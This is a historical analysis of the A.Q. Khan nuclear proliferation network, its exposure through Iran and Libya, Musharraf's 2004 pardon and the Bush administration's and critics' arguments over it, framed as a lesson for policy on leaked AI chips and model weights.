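# The American response to the A.Q. Khan nuclear network after 2004, and its lessons for AI leaks

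## The Khan network and how it was exposed

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea from the late 1980s until 2003 through a network of scientists, middlemen and firms in about a dozen countries. Until 2001 he headed Khan Research Laboratories (KRL), the state laboratory that enriched uranium for Pakistan's bomb and also built missiles, and Pakistanis celebrated him as the bomb's father. In February 2004 he confessed on television. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him a day later, and the United States, which wanted Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda, called the pardon Pakistan's own affair. People still dispute whether that was wise. Washington can face a similar choice when AI chips or model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model) leak through a country whose cooperation it values for other reasons.

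### Enrichment and the rules around it

Natural uranium contains less than one per cent uranium-235, the form that can sustain the chain reaction in a reactor or a bomb. Enrichment raises that share to a few per cent for most power reactors and to around 90 per cent for a weapon. Centrifuges do this by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in cylinders, so that the lighter uranium-235 begins to separate from the rest. A single machine achieves little, so a plant links large numbers of them in groups called cascades. The machines spin at twice the speed of sound and can take years to perfect, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Iran-Pakistan Atomic Link Seen* (2003). Enrichment is usually the hard step in making a bomb. In a 2007 estimate, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, American intelligence agencies judged that Iran would have to make its own fissile material (highly enriched uranium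 or plutonium), probably with centrifuges, unless it got some from abroad. A seller of working designs and parts can spare a buyer much of the delay. Because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, the buyer can claim a peaceful purpose until late in the process.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) allows five states to have nuclear weapons and requires its other members to forgo them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, inspects civilian programmes under safeguards agreements, which oblige a state to declare its nuclear material and facilities. Exporting countries agree common rules for nuclear trade through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had 40 members in early 2004. Pakistan, like India and Israel, never joined the treaty, and it was not in the suppliers'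 group either. The treaty's ban on passing weapons technology to other states therefore did not apply to Pakistan, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out in *Pakistan's Nuclear Proliferation Activities and the Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission* (2005). Iran and Libya were treaty members, so it was they who plainly breached safeguards when they bought from Khan without declaring it.

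### From buying to selling

Khan worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a contractor to URENCO, a European enrichment consortium. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, reportedly asked Khan to lead an enrichment project. Khan went home in 1976 with secret centrifuge plans. He also took a list of about 100 companies that supplied parts and materials, according to the Arms Control Association's *Turning a Blind Eye Again?* (2005), a history sharply critical of American policy. Pakistan lacked the industry to make the parts, so the list may have been as valuable as the plans. A Dutch court convicted Khan of nuclear espionage in his absence in 1983, but the conviction was later overturned on a technicality.

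From Pakistan, Khan bought equipment abroad. Firms or agents in Germany, Switzerland, Britain, the Netherlands, Turkey, South Africa and the United States took part in the trade, and shipments and payments ran through the United Arab Emirates. "They literally begged us to buy their equipment," Khan said in 2001. Arms Control Wonk's *The A.Q. Khan network* summarises reporting by the journalist Mark Hibbs that Khan's laboratory also hid orders for prohibited components inside larger orders of junk. Western governments stopped some shipments. The United States sent Turkey dozens of protests in the late 1970s and 1980s, with little result, and by the mid-1980s Pakistan was well on its way to producing weapons-grade uranium.

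Khan used the network that had brought parts into Pakistan to export them, starting with surplus centrifuges and components. From the late 1980s, KRL published technical papers to establish its credentials, with enough detail to be convincing but not enough for others to copy its work. It also handed out brochures at arms fairs. Later, Khan's middlemen ordered parts directly from the network's suppliers to be delivered to customers, so much of the trade never passed through Pakistan.

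President George W. Bush gave the official American account of the mature network in *Remarks at the National Defense University* (2004). Khan was its director, leading scientist and main salesman. His deputy, B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, used SMB Computers as a front for handling the network's money and shipping. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts to Pakistani designs and sent them to Dubai, while agents in Europe, the Middle East and Africa bought other parts, often through front companies that deceived legitimate manufacturers. The IAEA established in its closing account of the Libyan programme, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), that the network drew on entities in 13 countries for Libya's largest order alone. Although the know-how came from one source, manufacturing was spread so widely that a single supplier need not have known what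 the whole was for. The inspectors also found that much of the sensitive information, some of it on weapon design, was in electronic form, which made it easier to use and pass on.

### What the customers received

How much anyone knows about a customer depends mostly on whether inspectors gained access. The IAEA calls a state's account "consistent" when it holds together and matches everything else the agency knows. It uses a weaker grade, "not inconsistent," when it lacks the information to confirm the account but has no credible evidence against it. Both grades appear in its findings on Libya and in its report on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007). No comparable inspection covers what North Korea bought. In the table, the P-1 is Pakistan's older centrifuge and the P-2 is the more advanced one; the IAEA labels the Libyan versions L-1 and L-2.

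| Customer | What it received | When | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | P-1 drawings and some parts of two dismantled machines | 1987 | Fairly sure: the IAEA found Iran's account consistent with interviews and procurement data |
| Iran | More P-1 equipment, most of it first ordered by Libya | 1994–96 | Fairly sure about the deliveries; unclear who approached whom |
| Iran | A full set of general P-2 drawings | 1996 | Fairly sure: key network members confirmed it. No credible evidence of P-2 machines or parts |
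| Libya | Information on the P-1 | 1989–91 | Less sure: rests largely on Libya's word |
| Libya | 20 assembled P-1 machines and parts for 200 more | 1997 | Fairly sure: Libya gave inspectors access to equipment, records and staff |
| Libya | Two P-2 machines, then large numbers of P-2 parts | 2000–03 | Very sure: the IAEA checked equipment, payments and shipping papers |
| Libya | About two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride | 2000–01 | Very sure it arrived; officials suspected a North Korean origin |
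| Libya | Documents on the design and manufacture of a nuclear weapon | Late 2001 or early 2002 | Very sure it had them; their origin is less certain |
| North Korea | P-1 and P-2 designs, centrifuge parts, perhaps whole machines | Mid-1990s to perhaps 2003 | Sure that a transfer took place; unsure of dates and amounts |

In 1987 the sellers offered Iran far more than it admits taking. In 2005 Iran showed inspectors a handwritten page listing a dismantled centrifuge, drawings for a complete plant and materials for 2,000 machines (IAEA, 2006). What did arrive was of poor quality. Iran said, and network members confirmed, that it got the P-2 drawings at a meeting in Dubai to make up for bad P-1 parts.

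Libya is the best documented of the three, yet its first account to inspectors was wrong. In 2004 it told them that it had turned to Khan in 1995. Members of the network remembered otherwise, and the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* (2008) describes how Libya then dated the first contact about a decade earlier. Khan had offered centrifuge technology to a senior Libyan official in January 1984, but the official judged the scientific and industrial demands too great for his country.

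The evidence on North Korea is mostly indirect. American intelligence knew of at least 13 visits Khan made there. A Pakistani official involved in the later investigation reportedly said that North Korea ordered P-1 components between 1997 and 2000, and one press report gave a figure of 2,000 to 3,000 rotors. The common theory is that Pakistan, which was buying North Korean missiles, ran short of foreign currency around 1996 and paid in centrifuges instead. Musharraf has maintained that Pakistan paid for everything with money. Both governments at first denied any nuclear transfer, but Musharraf conceded one in 2006 (Congressional Research Service, 2006). Bush said that other countries had shown great interest in the network, and the analyst Josh Pollack argued in 2011 that India was a fourth customer.

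Libya bought centrifuge parts but had not completed a single cascade by April 2002. The P-2 components that began arriving that December, part of an order for 10,000 machines, included no rotating parts. Yet American agencies had estimated in 2001 that Libya could have a nuclear weapon as early as 2007. *Case Study* (2005), a presidential commission's chapter on Libya, reviewed the agencies' work and called it a fundamental error to equate procurement with capability. Iran did better with similar goods. It assigned only three researchers to the project at first and struggled for a decade with unreliable machines, but it had P-1 centrifuges working by the end of the 1990s and later built a plant for them at Natanz.

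### American sanctions on Pakistan before 2004

The United States had punished Pakistan for its nuclear programme before, and had twice stopped doing so when it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. A 1976 law, which Congress widened a year later, barred aid to countries that traded in enrichment technology or kept nuclear sites outside IAEA inspection. President Jimmy Carter applied it in April 1979, after the discovery of Pakistan's secret enrichment programme. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, told him that "our security policy cannot be dictated by our nonproliferation policy". In 1981 Congress let the president waive the ban for six years, and it went on to fund $3.2 billion in aid. From 1985 the Pressler Amendment required the president to certify each year that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device.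 The certifications continued until 1989, although Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of the CIA, later dated Pakistan's first bomb to 1987. In 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, President George H.W. Bush declined to certify and suspended all military and most economic aid. Pakistani commentators linked the decision to the Soviet withdrawal, but Washington denied the connection. Pakistan's nuclear tests of May 1998 triggered further sanctions. Congress soon let the president waive many of them, but Musharraf's 1999 coup and unpaid debts kept most aid frozen. After the attacks of September 2001 the United States lifted its nonproliferation sanctions, and the administration later asked for $3 billion in aid over five years.

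### Exposure, 2000 to January 2004

By then American and British intelligence officers were already inside the network. Bush later disclosed that they had shadowed its members and recorded their conversations. In 2000 they learned that shipments of centrifuge technology were bound for Libya. Britain waited until 2003 to break up the network so that it could find out how far the network reached. The delay yielded more intelligence, but in those years Libya received the weapon documents and the first large deliveries of P-2 parts.

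American officials reportedly took suspicions about KRL scientists to Pakistan in 2000. Musharraf's government investigated and in March 2001 retired Khan from the laboratory, but it made him a cabinet-level adviser and left him free to travel. Shortly afterwards Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, told the *Financial Times* that retired employees of Pakistan's nuclear agency could be spreading nuclear technology, including to North Korea. Within weeks another American official said the concern was really about missiles. Musharraf said in 2004 that the information had been too vague to act on. The CIA's unclassified half-yearly reports listed Russia, China and North Korea as key suppliers but never Pakistan, so members of Congress who relied on them would have learned almost nothing about the problem.

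The subject became public in October 2002, when a North Korean official reportedly admitted to an American envoy that the country had a secret enrichment programme, and newspapers reported that Pakistan had supplied centrifuge technology in exchange for missile help. On 20 October Secretary of State Colin Powell said on television that Musharraf had given him a "400 per cent assurance" that Pakistan had supplied no nuclear know-how to North Korea. Asked about earlier cooperation between the two countries, Powell replied, "I cannot talk about the past," according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Musharraf's 2006 admission shows that the assurance was false, whether or not he knew it at the time. In March 2003 the administration sanctioned Pakistani and North Korean entities for their missile trade but not for nuclear trade, as Squassoni (2003) recorded in *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a report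 for Congress.

The inquiry that led back to Khan's laboratory began in Iran. After media reports in August 2002 of a large underground plant at Natanz, the IAEA asked Iran to confirm that it was building one (IAEA, 2003). Inspectors first visited in February 2003. Iranian officials said they had developed the centrifuges themselves from open literature and computer simulation, and had never tested them with nuclear material. Samples from the site then showed particles of highly enriched uranium. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2003) reports that the agency's centrifuge experts recognised an early European design and judged that nobody could have reached that level without testing with uranium gas. In August 2003 Iran changed its account, saying that the programme dated from 1985 and that the drawings had come through a foreign intermediary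 around 1987.

Iran also blamed the uranium traces on equipment contaminated before it arrived, PBS (2003) reported. That defence was awkward for Khan because Iran could deny making bomb-grade uranium only by saying it had bought used equipment abroad, which left inspectors looking for the seller. In October Iran admitted testing centrifuges with uranium hexafluoride between 1999 and 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's Report on Iran* (2003). By November diplomats were telling reporters that the Iranian designs matched Pakistan's, and the IAEA had written to Islamabad.

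The network's Libyan business collapsed in the same weeks. American and British intelligence identified a shipment of advanced centrifuge parts at the Malaysian factory, followed it to Dubai and watched it being loaded onto the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship. In October 2003, after the ship had passed through the Suez Canal on its way to Libya, German and Italian authorities stopped it and diverted it to an Italian port. Several 40-foot containers listed on the manifest as used machine parts held components for about 1,000 centrifuges.

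Libya was already talking to London and Washington about giving up its weapons programmes when the seizure took place. The seizure gave the two governments proof of an active enrichment effort while Muammar Gaddafi was still deciding how much to admit, and the presidential commission judged it a critical factor in his decision to open the programmes to inspection. The commission thought his lack of progress towards a weapon may also have influenced him, and CIA analysts had seen renunciation as a natural next step for a leader trying to repair relations with the West. On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would disarm. Officials briefed the IAEA the next day, and from January 2004 inspectors began removing centrifuges, uranium hexafluoride and weapon designs to the United States. Some of the design papers reportedly carried Chinese text, which pointed to a design that Pakistan had long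 been rumoured to have received from China. Libya also named Khan as its supplier.

In October 2003, Armitage went to Islamabad with Christina Rocca, an assistant secretary of state, to present the American evidence to Musharraf. One Pakistani official said the evidence was so detailed that Khan might have had a tracking device on his body. Pakistani authorities detained KRL's Mohammed Farooq on 27 November, after the IAEA's letter arrived. On 17 January 2004 they detained another KRL director, Islam-ul Haq, while he was dining at Khan's house. Opposition parties called the affair an American scheme to disarm Pakistan. On 20 January the government barred its nuclear weapons scientists from travelling abroad. By the end of the month it had dismissed Khan as an adviser, and he was reportedly under house arrest in Islamabad.

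## The Bush administration's case for accepting the pardon

### The confession, the pardon and its terms

On 1 February 2004 Khan reportedly signed a twelve-page confession. Pakistan did not publish it, and the Congressional Research Service cautioned a year later that he appeared to have written it under pressure. Instead, Khan gave a short television address on 4 February. Khan (2004), in *[E]rrors of judgment related to unauthorised proliferation activities*, told Pakistanis that investigators had confronted him with their evidence and that much of it was accurate. He said that he had acted in good faith, that his subordinates had followed his instructions, and that the government had never authorised any of the activities. He did not say what he had sold, to which countries or for how much, and he asked his audience to stop speculating.

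Musharraf pardoned Khan the next day on the cabinet's recommendation, calling him a national hero who had made mistakes. He said IAEA officials could come to Pakistan to hear about the military's investigation, but they would get no documents and there would be no independent inquiry. He had earlier promised to punish everyone found guilty of leaking nuclear secrets. The Pakistani magazine Newsline (2004) judged that the reversal had helped calm public protest and avoided a trial that could have seriously harmed Musharraf politically.

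The terms of the pardon came out piecemeal. Powell telephoned Musharraf that weekend and said afterwards that the amnesty was conditional, which The Washington Times (2004) took to mean conditional on an end to all leaks. Pakistan's foreign ministry said the pardon covered only the charges made so far, to which Khan had confessed, and was "not a blanket pardon". In March Powell said "conditional" meant that Musharraf could revoke the amnesty. These versions are compatible but would have had different effects. For instance, if an old, unconfessed sale came to light, Khan could be prosecuted under the foreign ministry's version but not under the newspaper's. None of the versions required him to answer questions from anyone outside Pakistan.

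Khan kept his money, but his colleagues fared worse. Pakistan arrested at least five scientists and officials from KRL, and on 11 February it charged four civilian scientists and three retired officers. In Geo News' *Widow reveals AQ Khan was betrayed after his confession* (2025), Khan's widow, Hendrina, says that Musharraf verbally promised him a complete pardon and limited house arrest if he accepted the role of scapegoat, and soon broke his word. She has an obvious interest in her husband's reputation, but if she is right, Khan did not think he had agreed to the conditions.

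### What American officials said

On the day of the pardon, State Department spokesman Richard Boucher told reporters that Khan's punishment was for Pakistan to decide and that it was not for the United States to "sit in judgment". In remarks carried in *US Declines to Pass Judgment on Musharraf's Pardon of Nuclear Scientist* (2004), a report by the American government's broadcaster, VOA, he said Washington wanted Pakistan to find and stop the people involved, and to share what it learned because the network extended far beyond Pakistan.

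A reporter asked Boucher whether proliferation was acceptable as long as the culprit confessed and did not do it again. Boucher said it was not, but that each government chose its own penalties, and he denied that the pardon set a precedent. According to the transcript published with Khan's apology, he also said he would expect the investigators to examine who in Pakistan's government had known of the transfers. The United States had no part in the inquiry, which Pakistan wanted to run alone. When asked whether Washington was holding back for fear of weakening Musharraf, Boucher talked about stopping proliferation instead. A senior diplomat acknowledged to reporters that the risk of a backlash against Musharraf may have influenced the pardon. The diplomat would not rule out new sanctions on Pakistan, but said any decision would need a complex review.

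The White House went further than Boucher had. "This proliferation network is no longer," its spokesman, Scott McClellan, said the same day, according to China Daily's *US defends pardon of nuclear trafficker* (2004). Yet Boucher was saying that there was still a network to be found out. American officials went on making both claims for more than a year. In March, Powell said both that the network was destroyed and that its elements were being ripped up. In March 2005 Condoleezza Rice, by then secretary of state, said in Islamabad that the network's "tentacles" still had to be broken up, The Washington Times (2005) reported. The most charitable reading, which is coherent but much weaker than McClellan's claim, is that the officials meant Khan himself was out of business while his suppliers abroad were still at large.

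Powell was the administration's main voice on the pardon. On 6 February he called it a matter between a Pakistani citizen and his government, but said he would raise it with Musharraf. Arab News' *Powell Concerned Over Qadeer's Pardon* (2004) reported that "Goal No. 1" was to make sure that no Pakistani scientist passed on anything more. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, conceded that the pardon sounded "rather odd" but said that Musharraf had to manage his own national situation. After speaking to Musharraf that weekend, Powell said that the network had to be pulled up by its roots and that Musharraf had promised to share everything his investigators found. On 11 February, hours before Bush's speech on proliferation, the White House's *Press Briefing by Scott McClellan* (2004) added that Pakistan was a strong partner in the war on terrorism.

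By March some critics were alleging that Washington had let Khan off to please Pakistan. In Dawn's *Powell denies deal over Khan issue* (2004), Powell replied that the United States had given Musharraf the intelligence on Khan and had pressed him "very, very firmly". He said Musharraf had then interrogated Khan and his associates and made Khan confess on television, and that Washington was now getting a steady stream of information. This was a fair reply to the charge that the administration had ignored the affair. It does less to rule out a deal, because everything Powell said is consistent with an understanding that Pakistan would close the network and Washington would accept the pardon.

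Armitage sounded less satisfied. The opening statement at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing cited his assurance that American intelligence agencies were getting the cooperation they needed, but on 29 April he told another House committee that the administration was "impatient for even greater efforts from President Musharraf".

The most quoted defence came during the presidential election campaign. In a debate on 30 September, Bush said that the Khan network had been "brought to justice". Three days later CNN asked Rice, then his national security adviser, how that could be so. Dawn's *A. Q. Khan's network put out of business* reports that she replied that Khan was out of the business he loved most and that his national humiliation was justice for what he had done. Khan had certainly humiliated himself on television, but Pakistan's president called him a national hero when pardoning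 him, and many Pakistanis agreed.

### Major Non-NATO Ally status

On 18 March, six weeks after the pardon, Powell announced in Islamabad that the United States would make Pakistan a Major Non-NATO Ally, a status that Japan, Israel, Egypt and Australia, among others, already had. Countries with this status get preferential access to American military equipment, can receive surplus arms and can take part in joint weapons research. The Irish Times' *Pakistan welcomes non-NATO ally status* listed further benefits, including training on easier financial terms, and noted that the status carries no promise of mutual defence.

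The administration said it was naming Pakistan a major non-NATO ally in recognition of the country's part in the fight against al-Qaeda and the Taliban. The designation came on top of the $3 billion aid package, and on 24 March Bush also lifted the remaining sanctions imposed after Musharraf's coup. Roston and D'Souza's *Despite Khan, Military Ties With Pakistan to Grow* described India's annoyance that Powell had been in Delhi two days before the announcement and had not mentioned it.

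Powell made no nuclear demands of Pakistan in public. When a Pakistani television interviewer raised international inspections and the NPT, he answered that both were for Pakistan to decide (U.S. Department of State, *U.S. Will Designate Pakistan a Major Non-NATO Ally*, 2004). On 16 June, Bush formally conferred the status in one sentence, with no conditions and no mention of Khan (*Designation of the Islamic Republic of Pakistan as a Major Non-NATO Ally*, 2004). That November, the Pentagon notified Congress of possible sales to Pakistan of maritime patrol aircraft, anti-tank missiles and ship defence guns. The Congressional Research Service thought the designation was connected with Pakistan's decision to buy them.

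### The argument for restraint

No official laid out the whole case in one place, so it has to be pieced together from that year's briefings, interviews and testimony. It rests on four claims.

**Stopping the trade mattered more than punishing Khan.** A prison sentence would not have recovered any drawings from Iran or North Korea. Taking Khan out of the business, tracing his suppliers and learning what his customers had could still reduce the danger. Powell expressed this priority with the phrase "goal No. 1," and Rice, in her remark about humiliation, was saying that losing his trade was punishment enough.

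The claim holds only if the whole trade stopped, including the part that no longer passed through Pakistan and might continue without Khan. Leniency also had to avoid emboldening future sellers. Reporters raised this second concern with Boucher several times, and he answered that people would not conclude there were no consequences, since these might differ by case and by country. But if scientists elsewhere learned from Khan that the worst they faced was comfortable confinement with their money intact, then punishment would have helped stop the trade, and the administration was wrong to treat punishing Khan and stopping the trade as alternatives.

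**Musharraf's survival protected both the arsenal and the hunt for al-Qaeda.** He had turned against the Taliban after September 2001 despite opposition at home, and he had recently escaped two assassination attempts. His parliamentary majority depended on an alliance of Islamist parties. Prosecuting Khan, the most admired man in the country, at America's request might have brought Musharraf down. His successor would then have controlled the nuclear weapons and decided whether to keep pursuing al-Qaeda. Powell came close to making this argument when he told CNN that Washington was sensitive to Musharraf's political situation and tried to be considerate of it (U.S. Department of State, *Powell Says U.S.-Pakistani Relations Have Improved Since 9-11*, 2004). Outside the administration, the 9/11 Commission, the independent panel that investigated the attacks, that summer called Musharraf the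 best hope for stability in Pakistan and Afghanistan and urged a long-term American commitment to Pakistan.

This argument assumes that a tougher American line would have put Musharraf in real danger, and that his successor would have been worse. Neither was obvious in 2004. A survey that March found that 86 per cent of Pakistanis viewed Musharraf favourably, although 65 per cent also said they supported Osama bin Laden. According to the Congressional Research Service, most analysts expected the army to keep control of the country if he were removed. The army would then probably have kept the nuclear arsenal too, and the greater risk was to the hunt for al-Qaeda, which depended more on Musharraf's own choices. The argument is a reason not to insist on a trial, or on anything else that would have turned crowds against him. It is a weaker reason for not pressing him hard in private, and it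 does not by itself explain why Washington gave Pakistan a new status within weeks of the pardon.

**A humiliated ally would share less.** Powell told a Senate hearing that Musharraf had offered the conditional amnesty partly for the sake of "the process of uncovering everything we could about this network", as Dawn's *Musharraf kept US abreast of N-issue* reported. A suspect who no longer fears prison has less reason to keep quiet. Pakistan's government also remembered the aid cut-off of 1990 and suspected that America would abandon it again once Pakistan was no longer useful. On this view, it would cooperate more freely, about terrorists and about Khan, if it felt sure of American support.

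The idea about Khan works only if his interrogators asked the right questions and passed on the answers. Pakistan refused outsiders access to him, so Washington could check what it received only against other sources, such as Libya's records. The idea about the state works only if Pakistan responded better to reassurance than to pressure, and its earlier conduct gives little support for that. Armitage told a Japanese newspaper that Pakistan had been "very forthright" about proliferation for several years, according to Rediff's *Pakistan government clean* (2004). But Powell had raised his concerns with Musharraf by telephone in March 2003, and The Washington Times noted that Musharraf and senior members of his government were still dismissing accusations of wrongdoing a few weeks before the pardon. The arrests began only after Armitage's evidence and the IAEA's letter arrived. Even so, a government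 that gives way to private evidence might have resisted a public demand, and the administration's defenders can fairly say that it used private evidence.

**No evidence showed that top officials had approved the sales.** John Bolton, the under secretary of state for arms control, made this argument most fully to a House committee on 30 March. On the information available, he said, Khan had acted "without the approval of the top levels of the government of Pakistan". Musharraf took the same position, and The Washington Times (2004) quoted Bolton as saying that "we have no evidence" against it. In *The Bush Administration and Nonproliferation* (House Committee on International Relations, 2004), the committee's chairman, Henry Hyde, praises the administration for persuading Pakistan's leaders to act against a trade that had gone unchecked for years.

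Bolton's claim covered only whether top officials had approved the sales. Roston and D'Souza reported that he was certain some officials had taken part in the network and profited from it. His claim could also still be true if a general had known about the sales and ignored them. The significance of the lack of evidence depends on how hard the United States had looked, and American officials said they had neither asked to question Khan nor thought it necessary.

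The other claims depend on this one. If senior officers had been involved, the pardon protected them as well as Khan, and people with reason to hide part of the story were running the inquiry that Washington relied on for information. A reporter raised this with Boucher on 5 February, asking how the United States could trust an investigation run by people who might be implicated. Boucher, who had already said that the United States was not taking part in the investigation, replied that such questions "have to be answered on the ground".

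## The critics' case for holding Pakistan to account

American newspapers attacked the pardon at once. The New York Times called Khan's confession a "piece of theater", and The Washington Post accused Musharraf of trying to "whitewash" the trade, according to Dawn's *Pardon invites US media criticism* (2004). But the Times conceded that "realpolitik" might justify letting Musharraf look defiant if Washington had won something from him in private. Over the next three years, nonproliferation specialists and members of Congress from both parties built a fuller case, though most of them accepted that the United States had to work with Pakistan.

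The critics' case did not depend on whether Pakistan's leaders had ordered the sales. Edward Royce, the Republican chairman of the House subcommittee on terrorism and nonproliferation, told a hearing in May 2006 that either the government had been complicit to some degree or Khan had spread enrichment technology for years without attracting its attention. He called both possibilities "deeply troubling". Bolton's point that Washington had no evidence of approval at the top addresses only the first. A state that fails to notice its own laboratory exporting centrifuges is still accountable, though presumably less so than one that approved the exports.

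Critics often made three arguments together, though each can be right or wrong independently of the others. They said the pardon set a bad precedent, repeated the mistakes of the 1980s, and applied a double standard.

### The pardon as a precedent

The Christian Science Monitor's editorial, which Dawn also quoted, described Khan's penalty as "a slap on the wrist and a presidential pardon". On this argument, others tempted to sell nuclear technology would weigh the money against the likely penalty and conclude that they would face little punishment if they confessed.

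By 2006 critics wanted Pakistan to hold Khan's associates to account as well as Khan. Pakistan had just released Mohammed Farooq, the last of a dozen or so detainees, and its foreign ministry had implied that the case was closed. Royce said that Pakistan had prosecuted nobody from the network. David Albright, president of the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, told the same hearing that Pakistan needed to put its own citizens on trial so that nobody would "step into Khan's shoes". A year later, at the House Committee on Foreign Affairs hearing *A.Q. Khan's Nuclear Wal-Mart* (2007), Mark Fitzpatrick, a former State Department official at the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, criticized other countries too. He said that courts outside Pakistan had given Khan's associates light sentences and that most countries did not see selling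 nuclear weapons technology as a serious crime.

The critics' case assumes that would-be sellers were watching, and that prison would have frightened them more than exposure did. The evidence available by 2007 was mixed. UPI's *Khan Network Can Regroup, Warns Report* (2005) reported that Albright and his colleague Corey Hinderstein had little confidence that parts of the network would not re-form. The journalist Andrew Koch told Royce's subcommittee that Swiss police had stopped 60 tons of aluminium tubes on their way from Russia to Pakistan in March 2004, a month after the pardon. The shipping papers listed Henk Slebos, a known associate of Khan. The other parties dropped him and tried again through a middleman in Britain.

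That deal shows that some suppliers were undeterred, but the tubes were meant for Pakistan's own weapons programme, so it is weaker evidence of whether anyone would risk selling to a new Iran or Libya. Fitzpatrick testified that he saw no evidence of the network still operating. He said investigators were confident that none of its known members remained in the business, although only a handful were in prison. But he thought some less visible associates might be lying low. His testimony gives some support to the administration's view that exposure could end the trade without harsh sentences.

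Farooq and the other detainees escaped trial, as Khan did, though they were not national heroes. This weakens the argument that Khan's case was unusual because few people in a position to sell nuclear secrets can count on their country's gratitude for its bomb, so few could expect the same mercy. That argument is still a better reply to the critics than Boucher's denial that the pardon set a precedent.

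Washington was also slow to help prosecute people outside Pakistan, where the usual reason for restraint, protecting Musharraf's political survival, hardly applied. Albright testified that Swiss prosecutors had been asking the United States since spring 2005 for legal assistance in their case against Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco, whom investigators suspected of supplying centrifuge parts for Libya. A year later the prosecutors had not received even an acknowledgement. Albright had helped them write to an under secretary of state, but that letter also went unanswered.

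### Repeating the 1980s

Leonard Weiss, who wrote the Arms Control Association's history of the affair, made this argument most fully. As an aide to Senator John Glenn, he had drafted one of the 1970s laws that cut off aid to Pakistan, so he was partly defending his own work. In his account, Pakistan learned from the waivers of the 1980s that it could go on building a bomb as long as it helped against the Soviets in Afghanistan. Glenn warned repeatedly during those years that Pakistan's weapons technology would reach the Middle East, particularly Iran, and Khan's first known delivery to Iran came in 1987. Weiss used the phrase "the 'blind eye' redux" for what Washington did after September 2001, when it again lifted sanctions and sent aid, this time for help against al-Qaeda.

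His best evidence, which he gave to Royce's subcommittee, was a pair of smuggling cases twenty years apart:

- In 1984 American authorities arrested Nazir Ahmed Vaid for trying to export krytrons, fast switches that can trigger a nuclear weapon, to Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission. The rewritten indictment left out their nuclear use. Vaid made a plea bargain, and the government quietly deported him three weeks after his conviction.
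- In 2004 they arrested Asher Karni, a South African electronics salesman, for sending spark-gap triggers and other equipment to a Pakistani company that American officials called a front for the weapons programme. Federal investigators wanted to go to Pakistan to question the company's head, Humayun Khan. According to Weiss, the State Department refused permission. Karni went to prison for three years, while Humayun Khan, also under indictment, remained free in Pakistan.

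If Weiss had the facts right, the State Department was limiting an American criminal investigation after the Khan network was exposed. That is hard to reconcile with the department's assurances that it was pursuing the whole network.

Arms sales were another parallel. Weiss said that Pakistan had received F-16 fighters in the 1980s, deployed most of them near India, let China examine one, and altered the aircraft to carry nuclear weapons. Bush was now offering Pakistan more F-16s. Gary Ackerman, a New York Democrat, told the hearing that he could not see what use fighters, anti-tank missiles and submarine-hunting aircraft would be against al-Qaeda. A defender of the sales could answer that the weapons were offered in return for the Pakistani army's help and did not have to be useful against al-Qaeda.

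The argument depends on the claim that easing pressure on Pakistan led to proliferation and that keeping it up would have prevented some of it. Weiss wrote that taking nonproliferation off the table "will almost certainly result in proliferation". His claim fits the 1980s well but the 1990s badly, because Khan made many of his sales to Iran, Libya and North Korea after the United States cut off most aid in 1990. Weiss himself told Congress that the military cut-off had not slowed the network.

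Critics could still defend the claim in two ways. The first is to argue that the leniency of the 1980s had already let Khan build his laboratory and find his suppliers, so the punishment came too late. If so, pressure works mainly before a country has the technology, and Pakistan had it by 2004. The second is to argue that Washington withheld aid in the 1990s without pressing Pakistan about Khan in particular. F. Michael Maloof, a former Pentagon analyst, gave this some support in an opinion article for The Washington Times (2006). He recalled that his office had often asked the State Department during that decade to complain to Pakistan about Khan, and that the requests "fell on deaf ears".

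Lisa Curtis of the conservative Heritage Foundation, who had advised the State Department on South Asia until 2003, drew the opposite lesson from the same history. She testified to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that the 1990 cut-off had reduced Washington's leverage, damaged ties between the two militaries and left lasting resentment. The administration could add that, unlike its predecessors in the 1980s, it had confronted Pakistan with evidence and secured Khan's removal from the trade. This difference weakens the charge that Washington was simply repeating itself, but not Weiss's narrower complaint that it was rewarding Musharraf while he still refused to let outsiders question Khan.

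### One rule for friends and another for enemies

Washington treated Iran's and North Korea's purchases from Khan as grave threats, but it left Khan's punishment to Pakistan and made Pakistan a major non-NATO ally. In March 2003 the United States had invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist, and by 2006 its confrontation with Iran had become so serious that Albright warned of war. Weiss told the 2006 hearing that stopping proliferation required "rules by which all must live", and that letting friends build nuclear weapons while stopping only others was "a prescription for ultimate failure".

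He had a practical reason as well as a moral one. Alliances change, and nuclear technology can outlast them. Iran was an American partner until its 1979 revolution. Unequal enforcement may also make other governments less willing to help. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, cited Fitzpatrick's finding that less developed countries regarded the existing export controls as discriminatory.

The argument works, though, only if governments decide whether to obey or enforce the rules partly by looking at how Washington treats its friends. The critics offered little direct evidence of this. None of them named a country that had started a weapons programme or abandoned export controls because of Khan's pardon, and Iran and North Korea had begun buying from his network long before it. Weiss also conceded in his article for the Arms Control Association that there was no international consensus on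 how to penalise a proliferator. Pakistan had therefore not escaped a standard penalty that others faced.

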